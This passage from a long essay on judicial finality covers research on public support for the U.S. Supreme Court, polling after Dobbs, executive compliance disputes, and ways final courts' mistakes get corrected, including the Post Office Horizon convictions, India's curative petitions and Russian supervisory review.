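In 2000, the Supreme Court stopped Florida's recount in the disputed presidential election by five votes to four in *Bush v. Gore*, which made George W. Bush president. Gibson told his university's news service, WashU (2022), that neither this decision nor a later one upholding the Affordable Care Act undermined public support for the Court. He gives much of the credit to symbols such as the justices' robes and the grand courthouse. In a 2014 experiment, Gibson, Milton Lodge and Benjamin Woodson told people about a ruling they would dislike and showed some of them pictures of judicial symbols. The pictures strengthened the effect of existing loyalty to the Court on whether people accepted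 the ruling.

If robes help people accept a ruling, they help as much when the ruling is mistaken as when it is correct. Diffuse support explains how a court can survive its errors, so it can't be evidence that the court makes few of them.

### Whether a fair hearing makes losing easier

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied whether the way authorities treat people affects whether they obey. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts had a right to their obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for their fear of getting caught. Among those who had dealt with the police or a court, a procedure that seemed fair improved their view of the authorities more than a favourable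 result did. They cared about getting to tell their side, and about whether the officials were polite and seemed neutral.

Tyler had to rely on people's own reports of their lawbreaking. In 1993, E. Allan Lind and colleagues studied an actual choice made by litigants in federal lawsuits that courts had sent to non-binding arbitration. Either side could accept the arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Litigants who thought the hearing had been fair were more likely to accept the award. This is close to what a legal system needs from losing parties, since it spares the next court a case. But litigants who were content with the award may have remembered the hearing more favorably.

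Tyler's finding is harder to extend to the Supreme Court, because few of the people its rulings affect get a hearing there. In 1989 Gibson reported that Americans who thought the Court used fair procedures were hardly more willing than others to accept an unpopular decision. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski reanalysed his data and found an indirect effect, in which perceived fairness made the Court seem more legitimate, and this made people more willing to accept its decisions. Gibson replied that the effect might run the other way. People who already trust the Court may assume its procedures are fair, since few of them know what the procedures are.

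### Support after *Dobbs*

*Dobbs* severely tested the theory that loyalty to the Court survives disliked rulings. According to UVA Law, Gibson's data show that 63 percent of the public disapproved of the decision. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson 2024) compares five surveys of the public that used the same three questions about loyalty to the Court. The table gives the share of people who gave no supportive answers.

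| Survey | No supportive answers |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, just after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

The small recovery by 2023 could be chance, but the rise since 2020 is too large to be. Gibson (2024), in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy*, also concludes that *Dobbs* did substantial damage, after decades of documenting how little such rulings mattered. Each survey sampled different people, so the results can't show which individuals changed their minds. The surveys also leave a gap of more than a year before *Dobbs*, when other events could have moved opinion.

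Polls by party suggest that some of the damage came earlier. These are the shares of each party's supporters with a favourable opinion of the Court in Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 49% | 54% |
| July 2015 | 33% | 61% |
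| August 2019 | 85% | 57% |
| April 2021 | 67% | 65% |
| January 2022 | 65% | 46% |
| August 2022 | 73% | 28% |
| July 2026 | 69% | 25% |

The share of Democrats with a favourable view of the Supreme Court fell by 19 points between April 2021 and January 2022, months before *Dobbs*. During that period, the Court let Texas enforce a ban on most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. The share fell another 18 points by August 2022. Republicans' opinion of the Court had similarly fallen in 2015, after it upheld a central part of the Affordable Care Act and recognised a right to same-sex marriage, and it recovered once Donald Trump began appointing justices.

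This pattern suggests another explanation for the older findings, though a favourable opinion of the Court isn't the same as diffuse support. For a long time the Court gave each party some important victories, so few people had their loyalty tested for long. In a survey, loyalty would have looked much like rough satisfaction with the Court's overall record. After 2021, one party lost on several of the issues it cared about most and had little prospect of a different majority on the Court.

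In the 2023 survey, support for the Court was more closely correlated with belief in the rule of law (0.51) than with approval of *Dobbs* (0.29), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After Gibson controlled for people's other characteristics and values, approval of *Dobbs* had no clear effect of its own. He thinks democratic values may be rebuilding support, but a single survey can't show change over time, and people who lose faith in the Court may also become less keen on obeying the law in general. The safest conclusion is that loyalty still depends on more than agreement with the Court's decisions, but that enough disagreement can wear it down.

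### The polls of 2026

In July 2026, Gallup found that 33 percent of Americans approved of the way the Supreme Court was doing its job, the lowest figure in 26 years of polling (Jones, *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, 2026). Disapproval was at a record 61 percent (Semafor, *Republicans drive SCOTUS approval to new low, poll finds*, 2026). By September, approval was at 34 percent (Chalfant, *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds*, 2026). Trust in the judicial branch as a whole was also at or near a record low (Jones, *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*, 2026).

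This time the drop came from Republicans, whose approval fell from 79 percent in September 2025 to 58 percent in July. In between, the Court ruled against President Trump on his global tariffs, on birthright citizenship and, for the time being, on his attempt to fire a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Straits Times' *Trump’s attacks fuel US Supreme Court’s sinking public approval* quotes a conservative lawyer who attributes the drop to the president's attacks on the justices. The timing fits, but no poll can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the rulings. If either explanation is right, many Republicans were judging the Court by its results, as many Democrats had done.

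Other pollsters found much less movement. Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of Republicans viewed the Court favourably in August 2025 and 69 percent in July 2026. Pew asks about the Court in general, while Gallup asks about its job performance, so perhaps Republicans were annoyed with recent decisions but still thought well of the institution. The pollsters' different methods may also explain part of the gap.

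Shapiro, in *Why The Supreme Court’s Legitimacy Isn’t Defined By Approval Ratings*, argues that the Court's approval ratings reflect polarization and don't show a loss of legitimacy. Approval among Democrats was 12 percent in July, but it had already been about that low. He is right that disapproving of a court is different from denying its right to decide. But Gibson's surveys measured something closer to legitimacy, and they also showed a decline after *Dobbs*.

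Nobody knows how low support can go before obedience declines. When the Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026, Trump called two of the justices he had appointed "an embarrassment to their families". His administration still stopped collecting those tariffs within days, and it imposed new ones under a different statute to pursue the same goal.

### Who carries out a court's orders?

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has neither force nor will, only judgment, and needs the executive's help to enforce its judgments. That is still true. A federal judge can fine or jail people who disobey an order, but the marshals who would take them to jail work for the Justice Department. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for former Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio. This arrangement works as long as officials comply from habit or conviction, and it is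 weakest when the executive branch loses the case.

In March 2025, the Trump administration deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal to that country. A government official admitted in court that this was an error. On April 10 the Supreme Court, with no justice noting a dissent, held that a lower court could properly require the government to "facilitate" his release from custody there. Officials then argued that they only had to remove domestic obstacles to his return, and that judges could not direct diplomacy. The lower courts rejected that reading. Trump said in a television interview that he could get Abrego Garcia back with a phone call, but Abrego Garcia remained in El Salvador until June, when the government brought him back to face criminal charges. The two sides disagree about whether the government defied the order during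 those two months or obeyed a vague one.

A second dispute was about the timing and wording of an order. On March 15, Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers that planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador should turn around, but the planes flew on. The government said that his spoken instruction wasn't binding, that the written order didn't repeat it, and that the migrants had already left the country. The Supreme Court later threw out his order because the migrants had sued in the wrong court. Boasberg still found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, but a divided appeals panel vacated that finding in August.

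Boasberg relied on an old rule that people must obey an injunction until a court lifts it, even if it turns out to be invalid. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions on that basis against Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers, who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of an injunction of very doubtful validity. The rule is a harsh form of the settlement argument, since it punishes people for disobeying a decision even when they were right that it was wrong.

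Such disputes are hard to count. In July 2025, *The Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration and found accusations of noncompliance in about a third. These were accusations rather than findings, and the administration denied defying the courts. In January 2026, Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 orders that he said Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases, most of them about detained immigrants. The U.S. attorney there disputed his count. In New Jersey, the Justice Department acknowledged dozens of violations in similar cases but described them as unintentional. Even if that is true, the detainees were no better off, because people stay in jail when an agency is too disorganised to follow the orders.

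### Lower courts and interim orders

The Supreme Court also depends on other judges to apply its orders. In 2025 it issued many interim orders, which decide what happens while a lawsuit continues. It often gave little or no explanation, so lower judges had to work out how far an order in one case governed the next.

In June the Court suspended an injunction that had restricted deportations to countries where the migrants had no ties. Judge Brian Murphy thought that his related order protecting eight men held at a military base in Djibouti was still in force. In July the justices told him it wasn't. Justice Elena Kagan had voted against the suspension and still thought it was wrong, but she joined the majority in July. She wrote that a district court can't enforce an order that the Supreme Court has suspended. Later that month, in a dispute over the firing of consumer safety officials, the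 Court said that its interim orders don't settle the merits but should guide judges in similar cases.

In August the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health cancel several hundred million dollars of research grants that Judge William Young had ordered it to restore. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that lower judges may disagree with the Court's decisions but "are never free to defy them". He thought a short interim order from April, about education grants, plainly controlled the case, and he counted this as the third such episode within weeks. But whether Young had defied the Court is open to argument, since Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices would have left his whole ruling in place.

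Young apologised from the bench in September and said he had not realised that the April order was a precedent he had to follow. Many of his colleagues blamed the Supreme Court for such confusion. *The New York Times* sent questions to several hundred federal judges that autumn. Of the 65 who replied, 47 thought the justices were handling these orders inappropriately, though judges with a complaint were probably more likely to answer. An order without reasons can settle who wins for now, but a judge who is willing to obey it may still have to guess what it requires in a slightly different case.

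## How are a final court's mistakes corrected?

Obeying a decision that looks wrong is easier to justify if somebody can correct it later. Most corrections change either the rule the court laid down or the result for the people in the case, but not both. In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to sue Goodyear for paying her less than men in the same job. Congress changed the rule in 2009 with a statute named after her, but her case was over and Goodyear never had to compensate her.

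| What changes | Method | Who starts it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Overruling | A party in a later case | Strong reasons to abandon the precedent |
| The rule | Statutory override | Legislators | A majority for an ordinary law |
| The rule | Constitutional amendment | Legislators | In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
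| The result | Reopening by the same court | The losing party | An unfair procedure or, in India, a miscarriage of justice |
| The result | Referral back to an appeal court | A convicted person | A real possibility that the conviction will fall |
| The result | Clemency | A prisoner | The agreement of a governor or president |
| The result | An act quashing convictions | A government | A majority in parliament |

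### Overruling

For most of the twentieth century, Britain's highest court, then a committee of the House of Lords, refused to overrule itself. *Departing from Precedent* (Reed, 2023), a lecture by the president of the UK Supreme Court, recounts the reasoning. The judges accepted some individual hardship to avoid the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question. In practice, they strained to find differences between new cases and precedents they disliked, which made the law uncertain anyway. In 1966 they announced in a Practice Statement that they would depart from an earlier decision "when it appears right to do so".

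The House of Lords first explicitly used its power to overrule its own decisions in 1972. A six-year-old boy had been injured on an electric railway line after getting through a fence that had been broken for months. Under a 1929 decision of the Lords, landowners owed trespassers no duty of care. The Lords overruled that decision and the boy won, but the family that had lost in 1929 gained nothing from the change.

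Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, counts 14 cases in which the Lords explicitly used the 1966 Practice Statement to overrule a decision before the Supreme Court replaced them in 2009, and three since. Burrows, who is a justice, also lists cases in which the judges overruled a decision without mentioning the statement. In one of these, in 2018, five justices saved the tax authority £4–5 billion by overruling a decision that its lawyers had not asked them to reconsider. When a party does ask, at least seven justices sit instead of the usual five, so that nobody can complain that one panel of five has simply outvoted another.

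Rose (2022), another justice, noted that the statement is worded broadly but that the judges have applied it narrowly. The justices won't overrule a decision merely because they would have decided it differently. Reed cites an argument from a 1972 case that if a majority with one reasonable view could overrule an earlier majority with another, a third majority could restore the original view, and no point of law would ever be final. The regress of review would then continue through later judges instead of higher ones. The justices are more willing to act if the old rule causes injustice or confusion and Parliament is unlikely to change it.

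The U.S. Supreme Court has been overruling itself since 1810. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* uses the Library of Congress's official list, which counts a decision as overruled only if a majority of the justices said they were overruling it or used equivalent language. Through the 2024 term, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings had overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several, and Pew's figures add up to 292 overturned decisions, or 1 percent of all the Court's decisions.

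That 1 percent doesn't measure how often the Court is wrong. The justices have had little time to overrule their recent decisions, so the final figure for those will be higher. And an overruling, like a reversal, shows only that two sets of judges disagreed. When *Dobbs* overruled *Roe*, at least one of the two decisions was wrong about whether the Constitution protects abortion, but counting overrulings can't show which.

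Overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and for about 38 years in the most recent 20 terms. Justices serve for around two decades, so those who correct a mistake are mostly not those who made it. A party asking the Court to overturn a precedent needs more than a good argument that it is wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has asked for a "special justification" or "strong grounds". The Service adds that the justices have never given a complete list of what counts and that their choices are hard to predict.

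In June 2026, for example, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The case began when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without any of the reasons the statute required. She sued, and a federal district court ruled for her because of the precedent. Earlier decisions had already weakened it, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, the Court overrules it" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had raised the president above the other branches. She thought the Court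 was making a mistake by abandoning a position it had correctly held for 91 years.

### Override and amendment

If the Supreme Court misreads a statute, Congress can rewrite it. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 286 overrides of 275 decisions, about six decisions a year. They counted a law as an override if it rejected the Court's rule outright or would have changed the outcome of the original case or later ones. Overrides peaked between 1991 and 1999, when Congress overrode 86 decisions. They fell sharply after 1998, a drop Christiansen and Eskridge connect with the impeachment of President Bill Clinton.

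The law professor Richard Hasen had dated the fall in overrides to 1991 by searching congressional committee reports, which by then discussed court decisions much less often. Christiansen and Eskridge also checked a legal database for decisions that later courts described as superseded, which turned up most of the overrides after 1990. Both sides blame party polarization but, according to SCOTUSblog, disagree about whether the decline is permanent.

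Most overrides update an old policy, sometimes decades after the decision, rather than correct a judicial error. Christiansen and Eskridge distinguish these from the much smaller group of "restorative" overrides, in which Congress tells the Court that it misunderstood the law. A 1996 statute overrode fourteen decisions, most of which had already made habeas corpus harder to get, and made it harder still. Federal agencies often benefit from overrides, while prisoners and poor people rarely do. An agency was noticeably involved in 70 percent of the cases and got its way in three-quarters of those. Congress was also more likely to override a closely divided decision, or one in which a justice had invited it to act, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did in her *Ledbetter* dissent.

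Christiansen and Eskridge warn legislators that when an override adds a protection to one statute, it may weaken that protection in another. In 1991, for example, Congress made it easier for workers to sue when race or sex was one of several motives for mistreating them, but it didn't make the same change to the separate statute on age. In 2009 the Supreme Court treated that difference as a reason to make age claims harder to win.

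An amendment can replace the Court's reading of the Constitution, which an ordinary law can't do, but amendments have reversed the results of only a few decisions. The Eleventh Amendment stopped citizens of one state from suing another state in federal court, two years after the Court had allowed it. The Thirteenth and Fourteenth undid *Dred Scott*, after a civil war. The Sixteenth permitted a federal income tax 18 years after the Court had blocked one, and the Twenty-sixth gave eighteen-year-olds the vote in state elections about six months after the decision it reversed. After the Court struck down a federal child labour law in 1918, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924, but it failed, with only 28 of the necessary 36 states having ratified it by 1937. Congress passed another statute in 1938, and in 1941 a Court with new members upheld it unanimously.

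### *Korematsu* and the wait for a case

In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a citizen who had stayed in his home area after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. The government had told the courts that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy submarines. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had denied this, but the government withheld their evidence. Constitutional scholar Louis Fisher describes what followed in POGO's *Acknowledging Judicial Errors*.

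Researchers found the missing evidence in the early 1980s, and a federal district court vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1983, 39 years after the Supreme Court had upheld it. A commission set up by Congress had just blamed the wartime policy on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". In 1988 Congress approved compensation for the survivors. But the rule in the Supreme Court's decision stood until 2018, 35 years after the conviction was vacated, when Roberts wrote that the decision was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

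The delay was partly because the justices can normally overrule a decision only when somebody brings them a suitable case. The government never again removed a whole ethnic group from its homes, and it didn't appeal to the Supreme Court when the lower courts cleared Korematsu. Even in 2018, Roberts said *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the case before him, a challenge to President Trump's ban on travel from several countries. He discussed it only because Sotomayor had compared the two in her dissent. His remark didn't affect the outcome, so lawyers can argue over whether it overruled anything. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* notes that the Library of Congress lists *Korematsu* even though the Court never formally overturned it. Roberts didn't mention the 1943 decision that had upheld a curfew for Japanese Americans.

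### Edits after the announcement

The justices can also change the wording of an opinion without waiting for a new case. In a notice on each new opinion, the Court asks readers to report typographical and other "formal errors". The official text appears only in bound volumes, and the decisions of June 2008 took five years to be published in that form.

Some of the edits have changed much more than typing errors. Chief Justice Roger Taney added about eighteen pages to his opinion in *Dred Scott* after he had announced it. In 2014 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a dissent that the Environmental Protection Agency had once asked the Court for permission to weigh costs when setting air standards. The agency had argued the opposite, and Scalia had written the Court's opinion in that case. Lawyers noticed the error, and the Court quickly posted a corrected version.

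For most of its history the Court didn't say what it had changed, so nobody knows how many edits there have been. Since 2015 it has marked them on its website. An edit doesn't change who won the case, but it can change the reasoning that lower courts follow, and a lawyer who relied on the first version may never learn of it.

### When the top court reopens its own case

On November 25, 1998, the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest in Britain. Spain wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. Amnesty International had joined the case against him, and Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in the majority, chaired a charity that belonged to Amnesty. He hadn't told Pinochet's lawyers. *In re Pinochet* (Browne-Wilkinson, Goff and colleagues, 1999) records that they petitioned the Lords to set the ruling aside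 because of the appearance of bias. On December 17 five other judges granted the petition. RFE/RL reported that nobody had challenged a judgment of the Lords for bias before.

Pinochet didn't have to prove that Hoffmann had favoured the other side, because the connection alone disqualified Hoffmann. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said the Lords would reopen a case only for someone who had suffered an unfair procedure through no fault of his own, never just because they thought the first order was wrong. When seven judges reheard the appeal in 1999, they again denied Pinochet full immunity, but on narrower grounds that, as Statewatch's *UK* notes, greatly reduced the number of charges. In 2016, people whom Britain had removed from the Chagos Islands asked the Supreme Court to set aside a 2008 decision against them because the government had failed to disclose documents. The justices refused by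 three votes to two.

India's Supreme Court created a similar remedy in *Rupa Ashok Hurra* (2002). A party who has lost an appeal can ask the same court for a review. If that fails, the party can file a curative petition, a last request to cure a gross miscarriage of justice. The judges' two main examples were a party who never got a hearing and a judge who hid a connection to the case. A senior lawyer must certify that the petition has merit. The petition then goes to the three most senior judges and, where possible, the judges who made the decision, and it gets a hearing only if most of them agree. Only a handful of these petitions have succeeded. In November 2025 the court granted one and freed Surendra Koli, whose last remaining murder conviction rested on the same kind of evidence that the courts had rejected in his other cases.

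The Delhi Metro case expanded the remedy. In 2017 arbitrators ordered the city's metro company to pay a contractor about $360 million plus interest over the airport line. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Steps Forward, One Step Back?* counts four rounds of challenge in the next five years. A single judge upheld the award, two appeal judges set part of it aside, two Supreme Court judges restored it in September 2021, and the Supreme Court refused a review that November. On April 10, 2024, three Supreme Court judges allowed the metro company's curative petition, ruling against the contractor. According to ThePrint, they thought the 2021 judges had no "valid basis" for interfering with the lower court's well-considered decision.

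Nobody had hidden a conflict of interest, and both sides had been heard. Writing for the court in *Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Ltd. v. Delhi Airport Metro Express Pvt. Ltd*, Chandrachud (2024) relied on a general principle that the court may act against a miscarriage of justice. Verdictum's *Curative Jurisdiction May Be Invoked If There Is A Miscarriage Of Justice* quotes him as saying that the situations listed in 2002 were not "intended to be exhaustive". He also warned that curative petitions should not become a fourth or fifth stage of appeal. This petition seems to have been exactly that, since three judges replaced the decision of two colleagues because they disagreed with it.

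In 2025 India's Supreme Court recalled several of its recent judgments. In May two judges threw out JSW Steel's takeover of a bankrupt steelmaker, which JSW had been running for four years, and ordered the steelmaker's liquidation. In July a bench led by the chief justice withdrew that judgment, and in September it approved the takeover. In November a three-judge bench recalled another judgment from May, which had stopped the government from giving environmental approval to projects already under way. The vote was two to one, and the dissenter had sat on the original bench.

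Two other judges, Justices Dipankar Datta and Augustine George Masih, wrote that month that they had "painfully" observed a growing trend of new benches overturning earlier verdicts at the request of the losing side. Justice B. V. Nagarathna said in a speech that a judgment should not be thrown out because the judges have changed. The Indian court has more than 30 judges, who usually sit in twos and threes, so a litigant who loses before one bench can reasonably hope to do better before another. The second bench then acts much like Jackson's imaginary super-Supreme Court, except that both benches are drawn from the same group of judges.

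### Referrals and clemency

Criminal cases have some extra routes. Since 1997 the Criminal Cases Review Commission has investigated possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A convicted person can apply to it, normally after losing an appeal. The commission can't quash a conviction, but it can send the case back to an appeal court if it sees a real possibility that the court will. A referral usually requires evidence or an argument that the courts haven't already heard.

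The commission has referred about 3 percent of the more than 30,000 applications it has received, and roughly 70 percent of those appeals have succeeded. So about 2 percent of applicants win, close to the 1.8 percent success rate for 1952 that Jackson complained about in *Brown v. Allen*. Most applicants probably have weak cases, but the commission also misses strong ones. It twice refused to refer the case of Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he didn't commit. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2023 because of DNA evidence, and an official review later found that the commission could have helped him almost a decade earlier. Its legal test may make it cautious, because it has to predict how the appeal judges will rule as well as consider whether the applicant is innocent.

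If the courts won't reopen a case, a prisoner can ask for clemency, which is a pardon or a reduced sentence, from a governor or president, who can refuse without giving reasons. When the Supreme Court left Leonel Herrera to seek clemency in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), Chief Justice William Rehnquist called clemency the "fail safe" of the criminal justice system. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that a prisoner has no right to an act of grace.

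How often clemency is granted depends on who holds the office. In Texas the governor needs a recommendation from the state's pardons board to commute a sentence. As governor, George W. Bush oversaw 152 executions and commuted one death sentence, that of Henry Lee Lucas, who was in another state at the time of the murder, according to records. In 2003 Governor George Ryan of Illinois commuted the sentences of everyone on the state's death row, more than 150 people, because he no longer trusted the system. Some of them were certainly guilty, and a commutation does not overturn the conviction of someone who is innocent.

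### The Post Office convictions

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. The subpostmasters who ran local branches had to repay any losses they were responsible for. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted the subpostmasters itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010.

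English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who testified at Misra's trial had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office didn't tell the convicted defendants, and their lawyers saw the advice only in 2020. Until then, an appeal judge would have worked from the same misleading record as the trial judge.

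A civil lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters corrected the record. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Days later, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had often done so. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which had been receiving applications since 2015, then referred dozens of cases. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Misra's. It held that the defendants couldn't have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice. It thought the other three prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon.

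By January 2024, about three years after the first successful appeals, the courts had quashed 93 convictions. At that pace, the remaining 800 or so would have taken roughly 25 years. Many people never appealed, some because they had died and others because they wanted nothing more to do with the courts. The Post Office also told ministers that it expected to oppose more than 300 further appeals.

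That month a television drama about the subpostmasters caused a public outcry, and the government promised a law. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect on May 24, 2024, and at once quashed every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. The conviction had to be for an offence of dishonesty allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by someone working in a branch that used Horizon, and the Post Office or public prosecutors had to have brought the case. Nobody had to apply or produce evidence. Scotland passed its own act within weeks.

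The main objection was that Parliament was doing the courts' job. Lady Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a committee of MPs in January that courts had convicted the subpostmasters, and denied having approved a plan to undo the convictions by statute. Parliament could use the same power to quash the convictions of a minister's friends. The government answered that the circumstances were exceptional and set no precedent, but a later government doesn't have to agree. In the United States, Congress has less power over past cases. The Supreme Court ruled in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress can't order federal courts to reopen their final judgments.

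Ministers admitted that the Act also cleared some people who had stolen money. To receive compensation, either £600,000 or an individually assessed amount, claimants must sign a statement that they are innocent. Parliament could instead have told appeal judges to presume that any conviction based on Horizon was unsafe. That would have left the decisions to the courts, but people who had given up on the courts would still have needed to come forward.

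Out of respect for the judges, Parliament excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. So a subpostmaster who had appealed and lost kept a criminal record, while a colleague who had been convicted on equally weak evidence but had never appealed was cleared. That difference would be hard to defend. The best argument for the Act as a whole is that judges had already settled the question common to all the cases, whether Horizon's figures could be trusted, so hearing the remaining appeals one by one would mostly have caused delay.

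### Do corrections disprove finality?

In his article on POGO's website, Fisher concludes that American history refutes the doctrine of judicial finality, which he defines as the view that the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions are final unless the Court changes its mind or an amendment changes the Constitution. However, most of his examples are consistent with that doctrine. The child labour dispute ended because the Court changed its mind after 23 years. The Court took 74 years to disown *Korematsu*, and 79 to drop its 1936 claim that the president is the "sole organ" of foreign policy, which rested on a misreading of an old speech. Congress and scholars pressed for these changes but had to wait for the justices to make them.

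Emenaker's *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* would give Fisher better support. Congress later overrode the decision, at least in part, for 29.3 percent of the federal laws that the Rehnquist Court struck down. In some of those cases, Congress presumably accepted the Court's objection and wrote a new law that avoided it. The legislative veto is a clearer case of disagreement. In 1983 the Court held that Congress can't give itself the power to block an agency's decisions without passing a law. But agencies still ask congressional committees for permission before moving money between programmes, because both sides find the arrangement useful and neither wants to sue.

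Defenders of finality reply that these corrections come from outside the hierarchy of courts. Congress can change a statute and a governor can free a prisoner, but neither is hearing an appeal, so the Court's judgment remains final in Jackson's sense. That is a good answer for overrides, amendments and clemency. Fisher is right that elected officials can keep disputing the Court's reading of the Constitution, but a litigant who has lost still can't appeal. The answer also covers the Post Office Act, though the distinction makes little practical difference to a subpostmaster whose conviction Parliament has quashed.

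In *Pinochet* and *Delhi Metro*, the top court withdrew its own decision in the same case. The House of Lords kept its exception so narrow that a party still couldn't reopen a case just because it had a better argument. India's Supreme Court let a party do that, so every large company that loses there now has a reason to try.

Fisher's example of an uncorrected mistake shows that a final judgment can stand even after strong evidence against it emerges. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers, without looking at the report. After the Air Force declassified it in 1995, the families found evidence of negligence in it but no secrets. They asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived it, but the Court declined to hear them.

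## What happens when nobody has the last word, or several courts claim it?

India's curative petitions occasionally let a top court reopen its own judgments. Soviet law, and Russian law until 2003, went much further. Under a procedure called *nadzor*, or supervisory review, certain officials could have any final judgment in the country reopened at any time if they thought a court had applied the law wrongly.

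The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ryabykh v. Russia* (2003) describes rules that let prosecutors and senior judges challenge court rulings. Which rulings they could challenge depended on their rank, and the Prosecutor General could challenge those of any court, including the Supreme Court. They had no deadline, could suspend enforcement while they waited for a decision, and didn't have to explain why they chose one case over another.

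Anna Ryabykh, who lived near Belgorod, had saved for decades to buy a flat when the economic reforms of the 1990s wiped out much of her savings' value. A 1995 law promised compensation, but the state hadn't paid it. In June 1998 a district court awarded her about 134,000 roubles, nobody appealed, and the judgment became final. Nine months later the president of the regional court, who wasn't a party, had the judgment set aside and her claim dismissed. Nobody had told her about the hearing, and she learned the result five months later.

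The district court gave six judgments in her case altogether.

| Judgment | Result for Ryabykh | What undid it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Won | Ordinary appeal |
| June 1998 | Won | Supervisory review |
| June 2001 | Won | Ordinary appeal |
| September 2001 | Won | Ordinary appeal |
| February 2002 | Lost | Supervisory review |
| June 2002 | Won in part | Nothing, but a settlement replaced it |

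The European Court held that Russia had violated her right to a fair hearing. It reasoned that this right would be illusory if a higher court could quash a binding judgment because a state official asked it to. The rule of law requires legal certainty, which in turn requires res judicata. Higher courts may reopen a final judgment to correct a miscarriage of justice, but "the mere possibility of there being two views on the subject" isn't enough.

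The judges relied on their 1999 decision against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights' *Brumărescu v. Romania [GC]*, where the Procurator-General could also apply to quash a final judgment at any time. Romania's Supreme Court had used the procedure to cancel judgments that returned nationalised property to its former owners. The Committee of Ministers' *Resolution CM/ResDH(2007)90* (2007) deals with *Brumărescu* and 30 similar cases. (The Committee represents the governments and monitors whether states carry out the Court's judgments.)

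Romania later defended the procedure before the European Court of Human Rights as a way to correct judicial mistakes. It said the Procurator-General had acted in that case at a private party's request, and that the other side could have made the same request. Equal access would make the procedure fairer, but the winner still couldn't rely on the judgment.

Russia had a similar problem after a new code let the parties themselves apply for supervisory review within a time limit. In July 2003 a military court awarded a woman about 346,000 roubles for service abroad. Her unit asked for supervisory review instead of appealing, and in November a higher court took the whole award away. The Committee of Ministers' *Cases of Ryabykh and Volkova against Russia* (2006) still listed outstanding issues two and a half years after the Ryabykh judgment.

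Ryabykh lost the use of her court judgment because she couldn't safely spend or borrow against money that an official might take back. No court gave her a final answer she could depend on. The dispute ended when the regional government bought her a flat for 330,000 roubles and she dropped her claims.

Her case is an imperfect test of endless review, though. Ordinary appeals undid three of the six judgments. Officials used supervisory review three times, counting a 2001 application that revived her dismissed claim, and it helped her twice. She was also suing the state, and only state officials could start supervisory review, so some of the unfairness came from one side's control over reopening the case. The European Court said her eventual success didn't erase three years of uncertainty.

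### Appeals to an empty court

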